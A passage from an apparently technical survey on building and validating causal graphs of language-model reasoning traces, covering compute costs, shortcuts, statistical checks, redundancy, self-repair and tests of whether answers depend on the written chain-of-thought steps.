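4,208 tokens:     48 × 40 × 4,208 × 4,209 / 2      × 2 bytes   =   34 GB
65,536 tokens:    48 × 40 × 65,536 × 65,537 / 2    × 2 bytes   =   8.2 TB
```

A program that also stores the empty half of each matrix, where a token would attend to later ones, needs twice as much.

Models can handle long texts because fast attention code, such as FlashAttention, never stores these matrices. It computes the scores for a small block of positions, adds the block's contribution to the output, and reuses the space for the next block. For each position and head, the code only has to keep one number, Z, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. Any weight can then be recomputed from its score:

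```
weight(t, i)  =  exp( score(t, i)  −  Z(t) )
```

For the shorter trace, the Z values take up about 32 MB at 4 bytes each.

A researcher who wants to look at attention weights therefore has to switch to slower code that writes them out, or rewrite the analysis to work block by block, which is feasible for many methods. To find receiver heads, for instance, a program could add each block's weights to a table of sentence pairs and then discard the block. The table would need about 40 MB instead of 34 GB.

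Liang and colleagues take the block-by-block approach in DeltaTrace. Their backward calculation needs an average over all the positions that a token attends to, so it goes through the blocks once to collect the averages and again to compute the scores. The extra memory grows linearly with the length of the text, while the arithmetic still grows quadratically, so this saves memory but not much time.

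### Savings that change little

Deleting a sentence can't affect anything before it, so the model can store its intermediate results for the original trace, reuse them up to the deletion, and recompute only the rest. On average this halves the work. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), which presents shortcuts for finding which parts of a document influenced an answer, reports a speedup of about 1.6 times from this reuse with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. (AttriBoT and AttriCoT are separate projects.) The scores changed slightly because of rounding, but the ranking of the most important passages stayed almost the same.

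Reuse reduces computation more for patching, because a patch changes neither the earlier positions nor the layers below it. Recomputing only what can change cuts the 850 million tokens to roughly a quarter. Without reuse in resampling, the model would have to process the opening of the trace again for each of the 14,400 rollouts, adding another 30 million tokens to the total.

Batching means running several altered copies of the trace at once. It doesn't reduce the number of operations, but it keeps the GPU busier. Each copy needs memory for its own intermediate results, which limits the batch size. Wei and colleagues batch their runs as far as possible.

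Pan and colleagues save work in FlashTrace by treating a whole span of output as one target. Suppose three tokens in a step attend to an earlier "7" with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. A head copies the same vector v from the "7" each time, so

```
0.2 v  +  0.1 v  +  0.3 v   =   0.6 v
```

The program can add the weights first and compute v only once. For a span of M tokens in a text of N tokens, this reduces the number of steps from order M × N to order N. Pan and colleagues report speedups of more than 130 times over existing methods. They also say integrated gradients can take over 10 hours to explain one 5,000-token output.

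The sum is exact, but FlashTrace then scores the span as a whole. If the "7" pushes two tokens of a step in opposite directions, the contributions can cancel before scoring. The result also can't show which token in the step used the "7".

### From sentences to tokens

A cheaper way to get a detailed graph is to start with large nodes and look inside only those that matter. For the 4,208-token trace, a researcher could

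1. delete each of the 144 sentences (0.6 million tokens)
2. delete each token in the ten most important sentences, about 292 in all (1.2 million)
3. patch every layer at every token in the top two sentences (11.8 million)

Under the same assumptions as in the table, this would take a little over an hour instead of 2.8 days.

Liu and colleagues tested this kind of search on documents. They deleted whole paragraphs, kept those with the largest effects, and then deleted single sentences from the shortened document. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, the effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences. The first round is therefore unlikely to discard an important sentence.

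The correlation could be lower in a reasoning trace, because its steps repeat, check and contradict one another, while paragraphs from different Wikipedia pages are mostly independent. If two neighbouring steps have opposite effects, the effects could cancel, and the search would then skip both steps. Shortening the text is also riskier, because removing the less important steps may leave a calculation without the earlier steps that supplied its numbers.

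Coarse-to-fine search also works best for a single outcome, such as the final answer. A step that hardly affects the answer may still be the main cause of a later checking step. A researcher who wants the whole graph therefore has to keep every step that affects at least one later step, which may be most of them.

### Testing fewer things

Chang's DRTC saves work by testing only eight positions where the model is uncertain of the next token. In a trace of 263 chunks, that means testing about 1,000 pairs of a chunk and a later position, compared with about 550,000 if it tested every position. But a token the model is certain of can still depend on an earlier line. In the pens trace, the "12" in the second step would probably not be among the eight, so the graph would have no arrow from the multiplication to the subtraction.

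Group tests delete several sentences at once. If exactly one of 144 sentences matters, repeatedly deleting half of the remaining candidates finds it in eight runs. A group test can also reveal two sentences that state the same result, where deleting either one alone changes nothing. But the first run removes 72 sentences, and the remaining text hardly resembles a chain of thought. If many sentences have small effects, nearly every group matters, so halving saves no runs.

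Shapley values, a standard way to divide credit fairly, average a sentence's effect over all combinations of the other sentences. An exact calculation would need 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) versions of the trace. Researchers use random samples instead, but *TracLLM*, a system for tracing outputs back to long inputs, reports that such methods perform poorly, use a lot of compute, or both. Adding random pairs to AttriCoT's single deletions doubled the number of runs but barely improved its scores.

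A third shortcut is to run a smaller model on the larger model's text. Liu and colleagues used small Llama models to estimate which sentences mattered to the 70-billion-parameter one. Estimates from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the larger model's own scores, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Using the small model to choose a shortlist of passages and then retesting them with the large model can reduce errors. With a shortlist of ten passages, the 8-billion-parameter model found 85% of those that stood out for the large model. Combining several shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster.

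For a reasoning trace, the small model may misjudge how much the answer depends on the written steps, which is what the researcher wants to know. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that larger models may rely less on their written reasoning than smaller ones. Suppose the large model works out the answer to the pens problem from the question, while the small one needs the written steps. The small model's graph would then show the answer depending on the steps. Its shortlist might also leave out the question, so retesting the shortlist with the large model might not correct the mistake.

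Dropping weak arrows from a finished graph saves no compute, because the researcher has already measured them. Pruning saves compute only if it happens before the most compute-intensive tests, and then it depends on an estimate that takes less compute. Such an estimate can be poor. Wei and colleagues' shortcut of recomputing a single layer needs only one full pass, but on school mathematics it scored about half as well as deletion.

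### Measured times

DRTC took a median of 12.3 seconds per problem (range 3.7 to 17.0) on 24 mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Median peak memory was 4.9 GB, of which the model probably accounts for about 3 GB.

Liang and colleagues timed DeltaTrace and FlashTrace with Qwen3-8B, a model about five times as large. Over 16 examples, the median times added up to 11.4 seconds for DeltaTrace and 12.2 seconds for FlashTrace with one round of tracing, or roughly 0.7 and 0.8 seconds per example. Peak memory, including the model, was 18.8 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace.

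These times aren't directly comparable with DRTC's, because the texts and the kind of output differed, and the hardware may have too. A DeltaTrace run explains one span of text, so explaining all 144 sentences at 0.7 seconds each would take less than two minutes. Yuan and colleagues avoid repeating the calculation for each target by having VTrace build its table of direct scores once and use it for every generated token.

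### Limits that more compute doesn't remove

Some experiments are impossible without access to the model:

| Experiment | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Resampling | The reasoning text and a way to continue it from any point |
| Deletion | The reasoning text and the probabilities of tokens the researcher supplies |
| Masking, patching and gradients | The model's weights |

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private, and some show users only a summary of its reasoning. A graph of the summary could show how its sentences relate to each other, but not which parts of the hidden text influenced the answer. Running the text through an open model has the same drawback as using a smaller one, since the graph would describe the open model instead of the original. Both Bogdan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues built their graphs with open models of at most 14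 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues ran tests at 70 billion parameters, but on documents rather than reasoning traces.

Newer architectures cause a different problem. Some models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, combine ordinary attention with linear attention. In a linear-attention layer, a token doesn't look back at each earlier token. The layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at every position:

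```
kept        =  retention × old memory
correction  =  write strength × ( new value − value already stored under this key )
new memory  =  kept  +  key × correction
```

An experimenter could hide a sentence from all later text by setting the write strength to zero for its tokens. But DRTC's intervention, which hides a chunk from a single position, has no simple equivalent, because the memory mixes information from all earlier tokens. The layer also has no separate links between pairs of tokens to test. One of the models in Chang's experiments combines attention with convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions, so some information from nearby text may similarly get past a mask that blocks only attention.

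Resampling and deletion still work because they change only the text. DeltaTrace also covers these layers by following each contribution backwards through the memory updates. On Qwen3.5-9B, it had a better deletion score than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks.

No compute budget can cover every trace a model might write. A trace with 50 points where two tokens are plausible has about 10^15 possible versions. Macar and colleagues call the full distribution intractable. Even a graph based on resampling describes only traces close to the original, and another trace for the same question may need its own graph.

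Finally, reading the graph takes time. The 144 sentences have 10,296 possible arrows. At ten seconds per arrow, a person could check the strongest 1% (about 100) in 17 minutes. Checking the strongest 1% of arrows between tokens (about 88,500) would take 246 hours, or six working weeks. A token graph is therefore more practical as a database in which a researcher looks up one line and sees the few earlier tokens that influenced it most.

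## Testing whether the graph is true of the model

A graph can mislead even if the builder computed every score correctly. Its strongest arrows may come from sampling noise, sentence length, or the damage an intervention does. A builder can check for these problems one at a time, starting with the checks that take the least work.

### Repeating the measurement

With resampling, the builder can generate a second batch of rollouts, build the graph again, and correlate the two sets of arrow strengths. This correlation is the graph's reliability, and it limits how closely the graph can agree with any other method:

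```
observed correlation  =  true correlation  ×  √( reliability of A × reliability of B )
```

If two batches correlate at 0.5, even a perfect, noise-free method would correlate with one of them at only √0.5, or about 0.71.

Masking and deletion involve no sampling, so repeating them on the same trace gives the same graph. The builder can instead have the model write new traces for the same question and check whether similar arrows appear.

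Testing many arrows also produces false positives. A trace with 144 sentences has 10,296 possible arrows, and testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 515 false ones even if no sentence influenced any other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a famous case of this mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of tests.

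The strictest common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 rollouts on each side and shares near 50%, only arrows that change a sentence's probability by at least about 32 percentage points would pass. The arrows of 0.39 and 0.41 quoted earlier from the page-number trace would pass, but those of 0.17 and 0.24 would not. Less strict corrections keep more arrows but let in some false ones.

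### Comparing with matched text

An arrow can be reliable and still reflect only the length of the earlier sentence or its closeness to the later one. To test an arrow from a 30-token sentence to one three sentences later, the builder can collect other pairs that are three sentences apart, with an earlier sentence of about 30 tokens. Then

```
p  =  ( 1 + number of control pairs at least as strong )  /  ( 1 + number of control pairs )
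```

An arrow stronger than all 99 controls has a p-value of 0.01. Some of the control pairs will have real links, so a low p-value means the arrow is unusually strong for its length and distance, and an arrow with a high p-value may still reflect a real link. Chang's control for DRTC matched length but not distance, so closeness could explain part of its result.

### A model with random weights

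The builder can also run the whole method on a model with the same architecture but random weights. Such a model doesn't reason, so any structure that also appears in its graph can't be evidence of reasoning.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from hidden states. One probe predicted whether a film review was positive from the hidden states of BERT, an older language model. It did much better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish it at any layer from probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the token embeddings and remained after the random layers.

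Graphs of traces could have the same weakness. Suppose a random model spreads its attention evenly over 600 earlier tokens. Masking a 60-token sentence removes a tenth of what a later token attends to, and masking a 15-token sentence removes a fortieth. The graph's strongest arrows will probably come from the longest sentences, even though nothing in the model depends on what those sentences mean.

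The test takes fairly little compute for methods that hold the text fixed. Twenty random models are enough for a p below 0.05, and the builder can also randomize only some layers to see which ones the result depends on. The test doesn't work for methods that resample the text, because a random model would write gibberish. Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random model a low bar, and a graph could easily pass even if most of its arrows are wrong.

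### Predicting new interventions

A harder test is graph accuracy, or how well the graph predicts the effects of interventions that the builder didn't use to make it. Suppose the graph gives two steps strengths of 1.2 and 0.5 because deleting each one alone lowers the answer's log probability by that amount. If effects add up, deleting both should lower it by 1.7. The builder deletes both, compares the actual drop with 1.7, and repeats this for many pairs. The average error should be smaller than that of a simple baseline that uses only each step's length and position.

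The new interventions can also differ in kind from those used to build the graph. For example, a graph built by masking could be used to predict which later lines will change when the experimenter edits a number. This test is harder to pass, because a graph that only captures how the model reacts to masking will give poor predictions.

AttriCoT's scores come from perturbation curves, a common version of the test. The experimenter deletes the top-ranked units one after another and plots how far the log probability of the later text falls. A large area under the curve shows that the ranking puts units that matter for that text near the front.

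The builder can learn little about the rest of the graph from a large area. The curve depends only on the order of the units, so strengths of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same curve as strengths of 3, 0.2 and 0.1. The curve also doesn't test the arrows between the earlier units, or separate the effect of losing information from the effect of giving the model a text full of gaps. The area has no natural scale, because some texts become improbable more easily than others. To judge how good the ranking is, the builder needs to compare its area with at least the area for a random order, and preferably also the area for an order found by searching.

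### Do different methods agree?

Two methods that rest on different assumptions are unlikely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is useful evidence. Bogdan and colleagues compared their three methods on 20 traces:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Masking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Masking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
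| Receiver heads and resampling, score per sentence | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and masking, score per sentence | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

All four intervals lie above zero, so the methods agree to some extent, but the correlations are low enough to make relying on particular arrows risky. If the scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.20 means that an arrow in the top tenth by masking has about an 18% chance of being in the top tenth by resampling, compared with 10% if the two rankings were unrelated. For nearby sentences, the chance is about 24%.

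Noise in the resampling scores can't explain the low correlation alone. By the formula above, noise would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.20 only if two batches of rollouts correlated at 0.04, and the resampling graph would then be almost useless. Some of the disagreement arises because resampling measures total effects and masking measures direct ones, so a low correlation can't show whether one method is wrong or both are right about different things.

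The comparison is fairer for nearby sentences, because little text lies between them to carry an indirect effect, and the correlation is higher for these pairs. To check that closeness alone doesn't produce the correlation, the builder could compute it separately for pairs one sentence apart, two apart, and so on.

A language model's reading of the trace may not be an independent check on the graph. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o list which earlier sentences each sentence depends on, and their prompt told it to make sure that a path led to the final answer. A graph made this way will show the reasoning leading to the answer even if the model that wrote the trace ignored that reasoning.

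### Two sentences that state the same result

Suppose a longer version of the pens trace states twice that there are 12 pens. The experimenter deletes one or both of these sentences and measures how far the answer's log probability falls:

```
                      actual drop     sum of single drops     best linear fit
neither deleted           0                  0                    −0.9
first deleted             0.1                0.1                   1.0
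second deleted            0.1                0.1                   1.0
both deleted              3.9                0.2                   3.0
```

Deleting either sentence alone leaves the answer with 90% of its original probability (e^−0.1), but deleting both leaves it with 2% (e^−3.9). A graph built from single deletions gives each sentence a strength of 0.1 and doesn't show that the two together are the main cause of the answer.

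A linear model still fits poorly when the double deletion is also measured. The last column shows the least-squares fit, which gives each sentence a strength of 1.95 and is off by about 0.9 in every row. Fitting all four rows requires a term for the joint effect, equal to 3.7 when both sentences are deleted.

Redundancy also distorts perturbation curves. Add two other sentences, one about the sale with an effect of 0.5 and a plan with an effect of 0.3, and assume these effects simply add:

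| Number deleted | Order: sale, plan, first 12, second 12 | Order: first 12, second 12, sale, plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Average | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Single deletions produce the order in the middle column. An experimenter who stops after two or three deletions cannot tell from the curve what is missing.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found a real case in a master's project at Brown University. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in 256 traces with a fixed wording, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed one or both copies of the 511 and counted how often the next number changed to match:

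| Copy changed | Next number matches the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The final sum behaved similarly. In the traces, the model calculates the sum, then repeats it twice before giving its answer to the user. Changing only the last repeat never changed the answer, but changing both repeats changed it in 99.2% of cases.

This kind of redundancy seems to be common. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of cases, removing a single step or replacing it with filler did not meaningfully affect the model's ability to reach the answer. The paper attributes this to redundancy and therefore removes groups of steps instead. Measured redundancy also depends on the unit deleted. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026),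 a redundancy score rose from 0.33 for paragraphs to 0.51 for sentences, as one would expect if a paragraph often contains both copies of a result.

A step can also score near zero because the model never needed it. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut off 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models after each step and forced an answer. In six of eight combinations of model and dataset, the typical trace needed only its first step. They call the later steps redundant, but their measure starts at one step, so it can't show whether the first step contained the solution or the question alone was enough. The graph should have alternative routes through the text if the first step contained the solution, and a direct arrow from the question to the answer if the question alone was enough.

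### What the remedies take

The obvious remedy is to delete sentences in combination. The times below use the assumptions of the previous section for a trace of 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences:

| Remedy | Runs | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every pair | 10,296 (3.4 hours) | Misses results stated three times |
| Delete every group of three | 487,344 (6.6 days) | Leaves larger gaps in the text |
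| Delete all sentences that state the same result | One per result | Misses copies that the search doesn't recognize |
| Delete all copies, then restore one | One per copy, plus one per result | Also needs to find the copies |

The last two are the most practical. In the example, restoring either sentence after deleting both raises the log probability by 3.8, so each is enough by itself. The copies are easy to find when they contain the same number but hard to find when one has "a dozen" instead. A copy may also exist only in a hidden state, where searching the text won't find it.

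The model can also write new copies when it regenerates the text, so the experimenter has to resample repeatedly, as Macar and colleagues do, which takes more rollouts.

Two ordinary arrows can't represent the result, whichever remedy the builder uses. The builder could make the graph clearer by adding a node for "the value 12 is available", drawing an arrow to it from each sentence, and noting that either sentence is enough to activate it.

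### Several graphs that fit the same data

Redundancy can also leave several graphs equally well supported. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a small system. The input is 0 or 1, two parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. An explanation that keeps only A and sets B to 0 reproduces the output perfectly, as do one that keeps only B and one that keeps both.

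Different interventions can separate the explanations. With the input at 0, the experimenter sets A to 1, and the output becomes 1. This rules out the explanation with only B, which predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead also makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation with only A and leaves the one with both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple.

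Real networks are harder because nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. They recommend reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

Some researchers expect better methods to fix these problems. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are statistical remedies introduced case by case. Others would judge an explanation by its practical usefulness, but Méloux and colleagues argue that a useless explanation can also pass that test if there is no random baseline. They add that even if a network implements one true algorithm, as some believe, the evidence still has to distinguish it from the alternatives.

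The criticism applies more strongly to some graphs than to others. Méloux and colleagues accept that the effect of one fully specified intervention has a definite value, so "masking sentence 12 changes the predictions at sentence 66 by this much" is not ambiguous. Ambiguity arises when the builder concludes that the model got the idea from sentence 12, or prunes the graph to a few arrows that are enough to reproduce the answer.

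### Self-repair

In the examples so far, both copies are there from the start. A model can also compensate after the experimenter removes something, because later layers respond to the removal. Researchers call this self-repair.

Suppose that one attention head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. A head in a later layer adds nothing while the first is working, but adds 2.4 when the first is silent:

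```
removed            change in logit
first head         −3.0 + 2.4  =  −0.6
later head                         0
both                              −3.0
```

The first head seems only a fifth as important as it is, and the later one seems to do nothing. Kang and colleagues recount that a 2022 study of GPT-2 small found "backup heads" of this kind. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a more general "hydra effect", in which other pathways compensate when one is removed and preserve the model's behaviour.

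An experimenter can measure the compensation by removing the first head while holding the later layers' outputs at their original values. In this example, the logit would fall by the full 3.0 instead of 0.6, so the compensation is 2.4. But holding the later layers fixed also blocks any normal use they make of the first head's output, so neither 3.0 nor 0.6 is simply the correct measure of the head's effect.

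Long traces give the model more chances to redo a calculation or correct an error many lines later. Bogdan and colleagues suggest this may be why disabling 256 of their model's 1,920 attention heads lowered accuracy only moderately. They didn't test this explanation, and they list error correction among the things their analysis leaves out.

### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues argue that an intervention can change more than the part it targets. When they changed the second 511 in "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 =" to 611, the model continued with 641 in only 21.1% of cases. An ordinary graph would have a weak arrow from the changed number to the sum.

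They then repeated the edit but forced the model to use attention patterns from other, unedited addition problems, and it continued with 641 in 73.3% of cases. Forcing attention patterns could have caused the difference by itself, so they also tried patterns from problems with the same kind of edit. The model then continued with 641 in 14.7% of cases. It therefore seems to attend differently when a number looks wrong, and to rely on that number less.

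Patching supports the same conclusion. When Kang and colleagues inserted the changed number's hidden state only at a middle layer, between about 5 and 19, the model mostly followed the change. At earlier or later layers, it mostly kept the original result. They think the early layers detect the inconsistency, so a change inserted after them goes undetected. Subtracting a direction associated with doubt from the hidden state also raised the share of cases in which the model followed the change, from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. They call this result inconclusive because the changed numbers' hidden states didn't contain more of that direction than normal ones.

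The 73.3% isn't the true strength of the arrow either, because forcing attention is also an intervention. At another step of the addition, forcing attention patterns from edited runs made the model produce seemingly random numbers. The experiments cover one simple task with standardized text, but they show convincingly that the measured strength of an arrow can depend on how the experimenter tests it.

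The two percentages partly measure different things. The 21.1% describes what the model does when its text contains a contradiction, which matters for predicting how it handles its own mistakes. The 73.3% is probably closer to how much the model relies on the number when the text is consistent.

When both copies of the 511 were changed to 611, the model always continued with 641, even though the line then contained the false sum 111 + 400 = 611. So when only one copy was changed, the mismatch between the copies, rather than the wrong sum, seems to have stopped the model from following the edit. Anyone who edits a number to test a graph should therefore change every copy of it.

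## Reading the graph: does the reasoning pass through the written steps?

If a graph holds up in these tests, its shape can show whether the answer came from the written steps. There are three possible patterns:

```
through the steps    question → steps → answer
around the steps     question → steps     and   question → answer
both                 question → steps → answer   and   question → answer
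```

Model A from the first section has the first pattern, and model B has the second. In model B, the question produces the steps, but the answer doesn't depend on them. Any real model could have the third, since a transformer can attend to both the question and the steps.

### Making the question and the steps disagree

As long as the question and the steps lead to the same answer, the patterns look alike. The experimenter can separate them by changing "3 boxes" to "2 boxes" in the question and keeping the old steps: "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. Answer:". The new question leads to 2 × 4 − 5 = 3, while the steps lead to 7. It's worth running the reverse case too, with the old question and the steps for two boxes:

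| Question | Written steps | Model A answers | Model B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 boxes | 12, then 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 boxes | 12, then 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 boxes | 8, then 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 boxes | 8, then 3 | 3 | 3 |

A model that uses both sources will probably follow each one some of the time. Over many problems, its answer might match the steps in 70% of cases, the question in 25%, and neither in the rest. But these percentages only measure which source the model follows when the two disagree. A model could work out the answer from the question every time and still use the written result whenever they differ. It would then follow the steps in 100% of cases, and the experimenter wouldn't detect that it had also worked out the answer from the question.

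An answer of 3 in the second row is ambiguous as well. The colon after "Answer" may have taken the number of boxes straight from the question. Or the model may have worked out the 3 earlier, while it was processing the words "12 − 5 = 7", because the hidden states at those words can attend to "2 boxes" too. A second test separates the words from what the model computes at their positions:

1. Run the model on the "2 boxes" question with the old steps, and store the hidden states at the steps.
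2. Run it on the "3 boxes" question with the same steps.
3. Repeat the second run, but insert the stored states at the steps.

The words of the steps are identical in both runs, so the states differ only in the information they carry from the question. If the answer changes from 7 to 3, the positions of the steps hold a calculation that isn't written in the steps. If it stays at 7, the model more likely used the question directly when it answered.

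A graph of text would show the hidden calculation as an arrow from the question to the answer, whereas a graph of hidden states would show it passing through the steps. Nobody could find it by reading those steps.

### Cutting the chain short, and filling it with dots

Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran a simpler test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cutting the chain of thought off at different points and having the model answer from what remained. If the answer matched the one after the full chain, the model apparently didn't need the part that was cut. How often the answers matched varied a lot between tasks. Like any test that forces an early answer, this one doesn't show what the model would have gone on to write.

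Replacing the whole chain with dots didn't raise accuracy, so the models tested seem to have needed the words and not just the extra positions.

A model can learn to use empty positions, though. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to use dots to solve two artificial tasks that they couldn't solve when answering immediately. Learning this was difficult and required specially designed training data. Every dot is the same token, so it carries no result to the next position. Dots let a model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of calculations that depend on each other.

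A trace of dots is an extreme case for the two tests. The first test can't be applied because the dots say nothing that could contradict the question. The second could still show a large effect, because most of the computation may happen in the hidden states at the dots.

### Arithmetic with nine models

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for the point at which a model knows its answer. They used small systems of equations with single-digit values. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three worked examples, the model writes

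```
A = 1 + B,   B = 2 + 3,   B = 5,   A = 1 + B,   A = 1 + 5,   A = 6
```

They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable to read the variable's value from the hidden state, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They count a value as readable from the first position where the probe for at least one layer is right more than 90% of the time.

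In nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, B became readable in the equation "B = 5" and A in the last equation, "A = 6". Before the models began to write, the best probe for A was 18% to 26% accurate. Its accuracy was exactly 17.8% for five of the nine models, so those probes had probably learned to guess the most common digit.

Probe results from before the chain are more informative than those from inside it. Just before a model writes "5", its last hidden state has to favour 5 over other digits, so a probe there is almost bound to succeed. Low accuracy before the chain suggests that the model hadn't solved the problem while reading it.

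That suggestion is not conclusive, because a linear probe can only find values that the model stores in a simple form. The training and test problems also had no equations in common, so the probe had to cope with sums it had never seen. And a model could wait until the very end before working the answer out from the question. Results for other output formats, all for Qwen2.5-7B, show that this last possibility is a serious one:

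| What the model writes | Correct answers | A readable before writing | B readable before writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 100% | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Only "B = 5, A = 6" | 99.5% | 34.8% | 69.7% |
| Only "A = 6" | 77.8% | 40.8% | 69.1% |

The model solves more than three quarters of these problems with no written steps, so it has a direct route from the question to the answer. Yet the probes could read A in only 40.8% of cases before the model started to write. The model either finishes the calculation at the last moment or stores the result in a form the probes can't detect. The table also suggests that the model calculates further ahead when it has less room to write.

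### Does the model use the route it has?

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to find out which route Qwen2.5-7B uses when it writes all the steps. They took two problems with the same layout and copied hidden states from the first into the second, one equation and four layers at a time. The second problem's text was unchanged, and the model generated only the token under study. A patch succeeded if the model wrote the first problem's value instead of the second's.

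Patches to the written steps changed the final answer strongly, while patches to the question had only a limited effect. The influence also came from close by. A patch worked only if it hit the equation that the model was writing, the latest equation with the necessary calculation, or the latest one that stated a necessary value. The result is a simple chain:

```
"B = 2 + 3" (in the steps)   →   "B = 5"   →   "A = 1 + 5"   →   "A = 6"
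```

The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on "B = 5" but hardly on the earlier "B = 2 + 3". The model therefore seems to copy the result it wrote rather than redo the sum.

The test is more likely to miss the influence of the question than that of the written steps. In one of Kudo and colleagues' examples, the first problem is A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, with the answer 7, and the second is A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, with the answer 6. Suppose a model works everything out from the question and ignores its written steps. Copying only the states for "B = 2 + 4" from the first problem into the second makes it compute 2 + 6 = 8, and copying only those for "A = 1 + B" makes it compute 1 + 4 = 5. Neither patch counts as a success, because neither produces 7. The last written step, "A = 1 + 6", contains everything needed for the 7, so patching it alone is enough in a model that uses its steps. Kudo and colleagues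 also recorded how often the output stayed the same, which is the right measure for catching cases where the question matters but the patch doesn't produce 7.

The intermediate result B doesn't have this problem, because a single equation in the question is enough to work it out. Patching that equation had almost no effect on the "5" in "B = 5", but patching its copy in the written steps did affect it. This is the paper's best evidence that the calculation runs through the written steps. The difference between the two effects was clearest in the Qwen models other than Qwen2.5-Math. Other model families showed a weak link from the question to "B = 5".

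So a model that can often bypass the steps doesn't necessarily do so once it has written them. It is uncertain how far this extends, because the examples in the prompt dictated the steps and the problems had one correct order of work. Kudo and colleagues limit their conclusion to this controlled setting and note that models may behave differently on tasks too simple to need a chain of thought.

### A readable value may go unused

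The same experiment shows why a probe can't replace an intervention. Probes could read the value of B from the hidden states near the end of "B = 2 + 3" in the question in about half of the cases. But patching those hidden states hardly changed what the model wrote for B, so the model was getting the value from somewhere else.

Probe accuracy shows that a classifier can distinguish the hidden states for different values, but not that any later layer uses the difference. In problems that included an unnecessary equation, a probe could read the unneeded variable in 43.7% of cases before the chain of thought and in 23.7% during it. When Llama3.2-3B got a problem wrong, the correct value had often been readable earlier. A graph with an arrow for every readable value would therefore contain many arrows for values the model doesn't use.

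The same caution applies to types of reasoning. A classifier may tell calculation from planning better in some layers than in others, but it could be responding to digits and typical phrases, so those layers need not be where the model calculates or plans. To test whether they are, an experimenter would have to push the hidden state along the classifier's direction, see whether the model starts to calculate, and compare the result with pushes of equal size in random directions.

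### Ordinary models and reasoning-trained ones

*Correlation or Causation* compares models over a wider range of tasks with a much coarser graph, which has one node each for the instruction, the steps and the answer. For reasoning models, the graph also has a node for the "thinking", the long exploratory text they write before they set out their solution. The researchers test the arrow from the steps to the answer by replacing parts of the steps with random content and keeping everything else the same. They test the arrow from the instruction by adding a false hint such as "I think the answer is w".

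Here is how random steps changed the accuracy of GPT-4 and of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model:

| Task | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.8% → 99.4% | 99.6% → 27.8% |
| Multiplication | 81.6% → 4.0% | 99.0% → 65.2% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 70.8% → 62.6% | 89.3% → 79.3% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 68.6% → 63.7% | 79.9% → 63.7% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 68.8% → 68.3% | 80.7% → 74.0% |

The drop was statistically significant on every task for DeepSeek-R1, but only on multiplication and ProofWriter for GPT-4. The paper's ideal is a causal chain, in which the steps affect the answer and the hint doesn't. DeepSeek-R1 met this standard on five of six tasks and GPT-4 on two.

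The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The link from steps to answer grew stronger during this training. Distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, had much the same weaknesses as ordinary models. Instruction-tuning and training on human preferences weakened the link.

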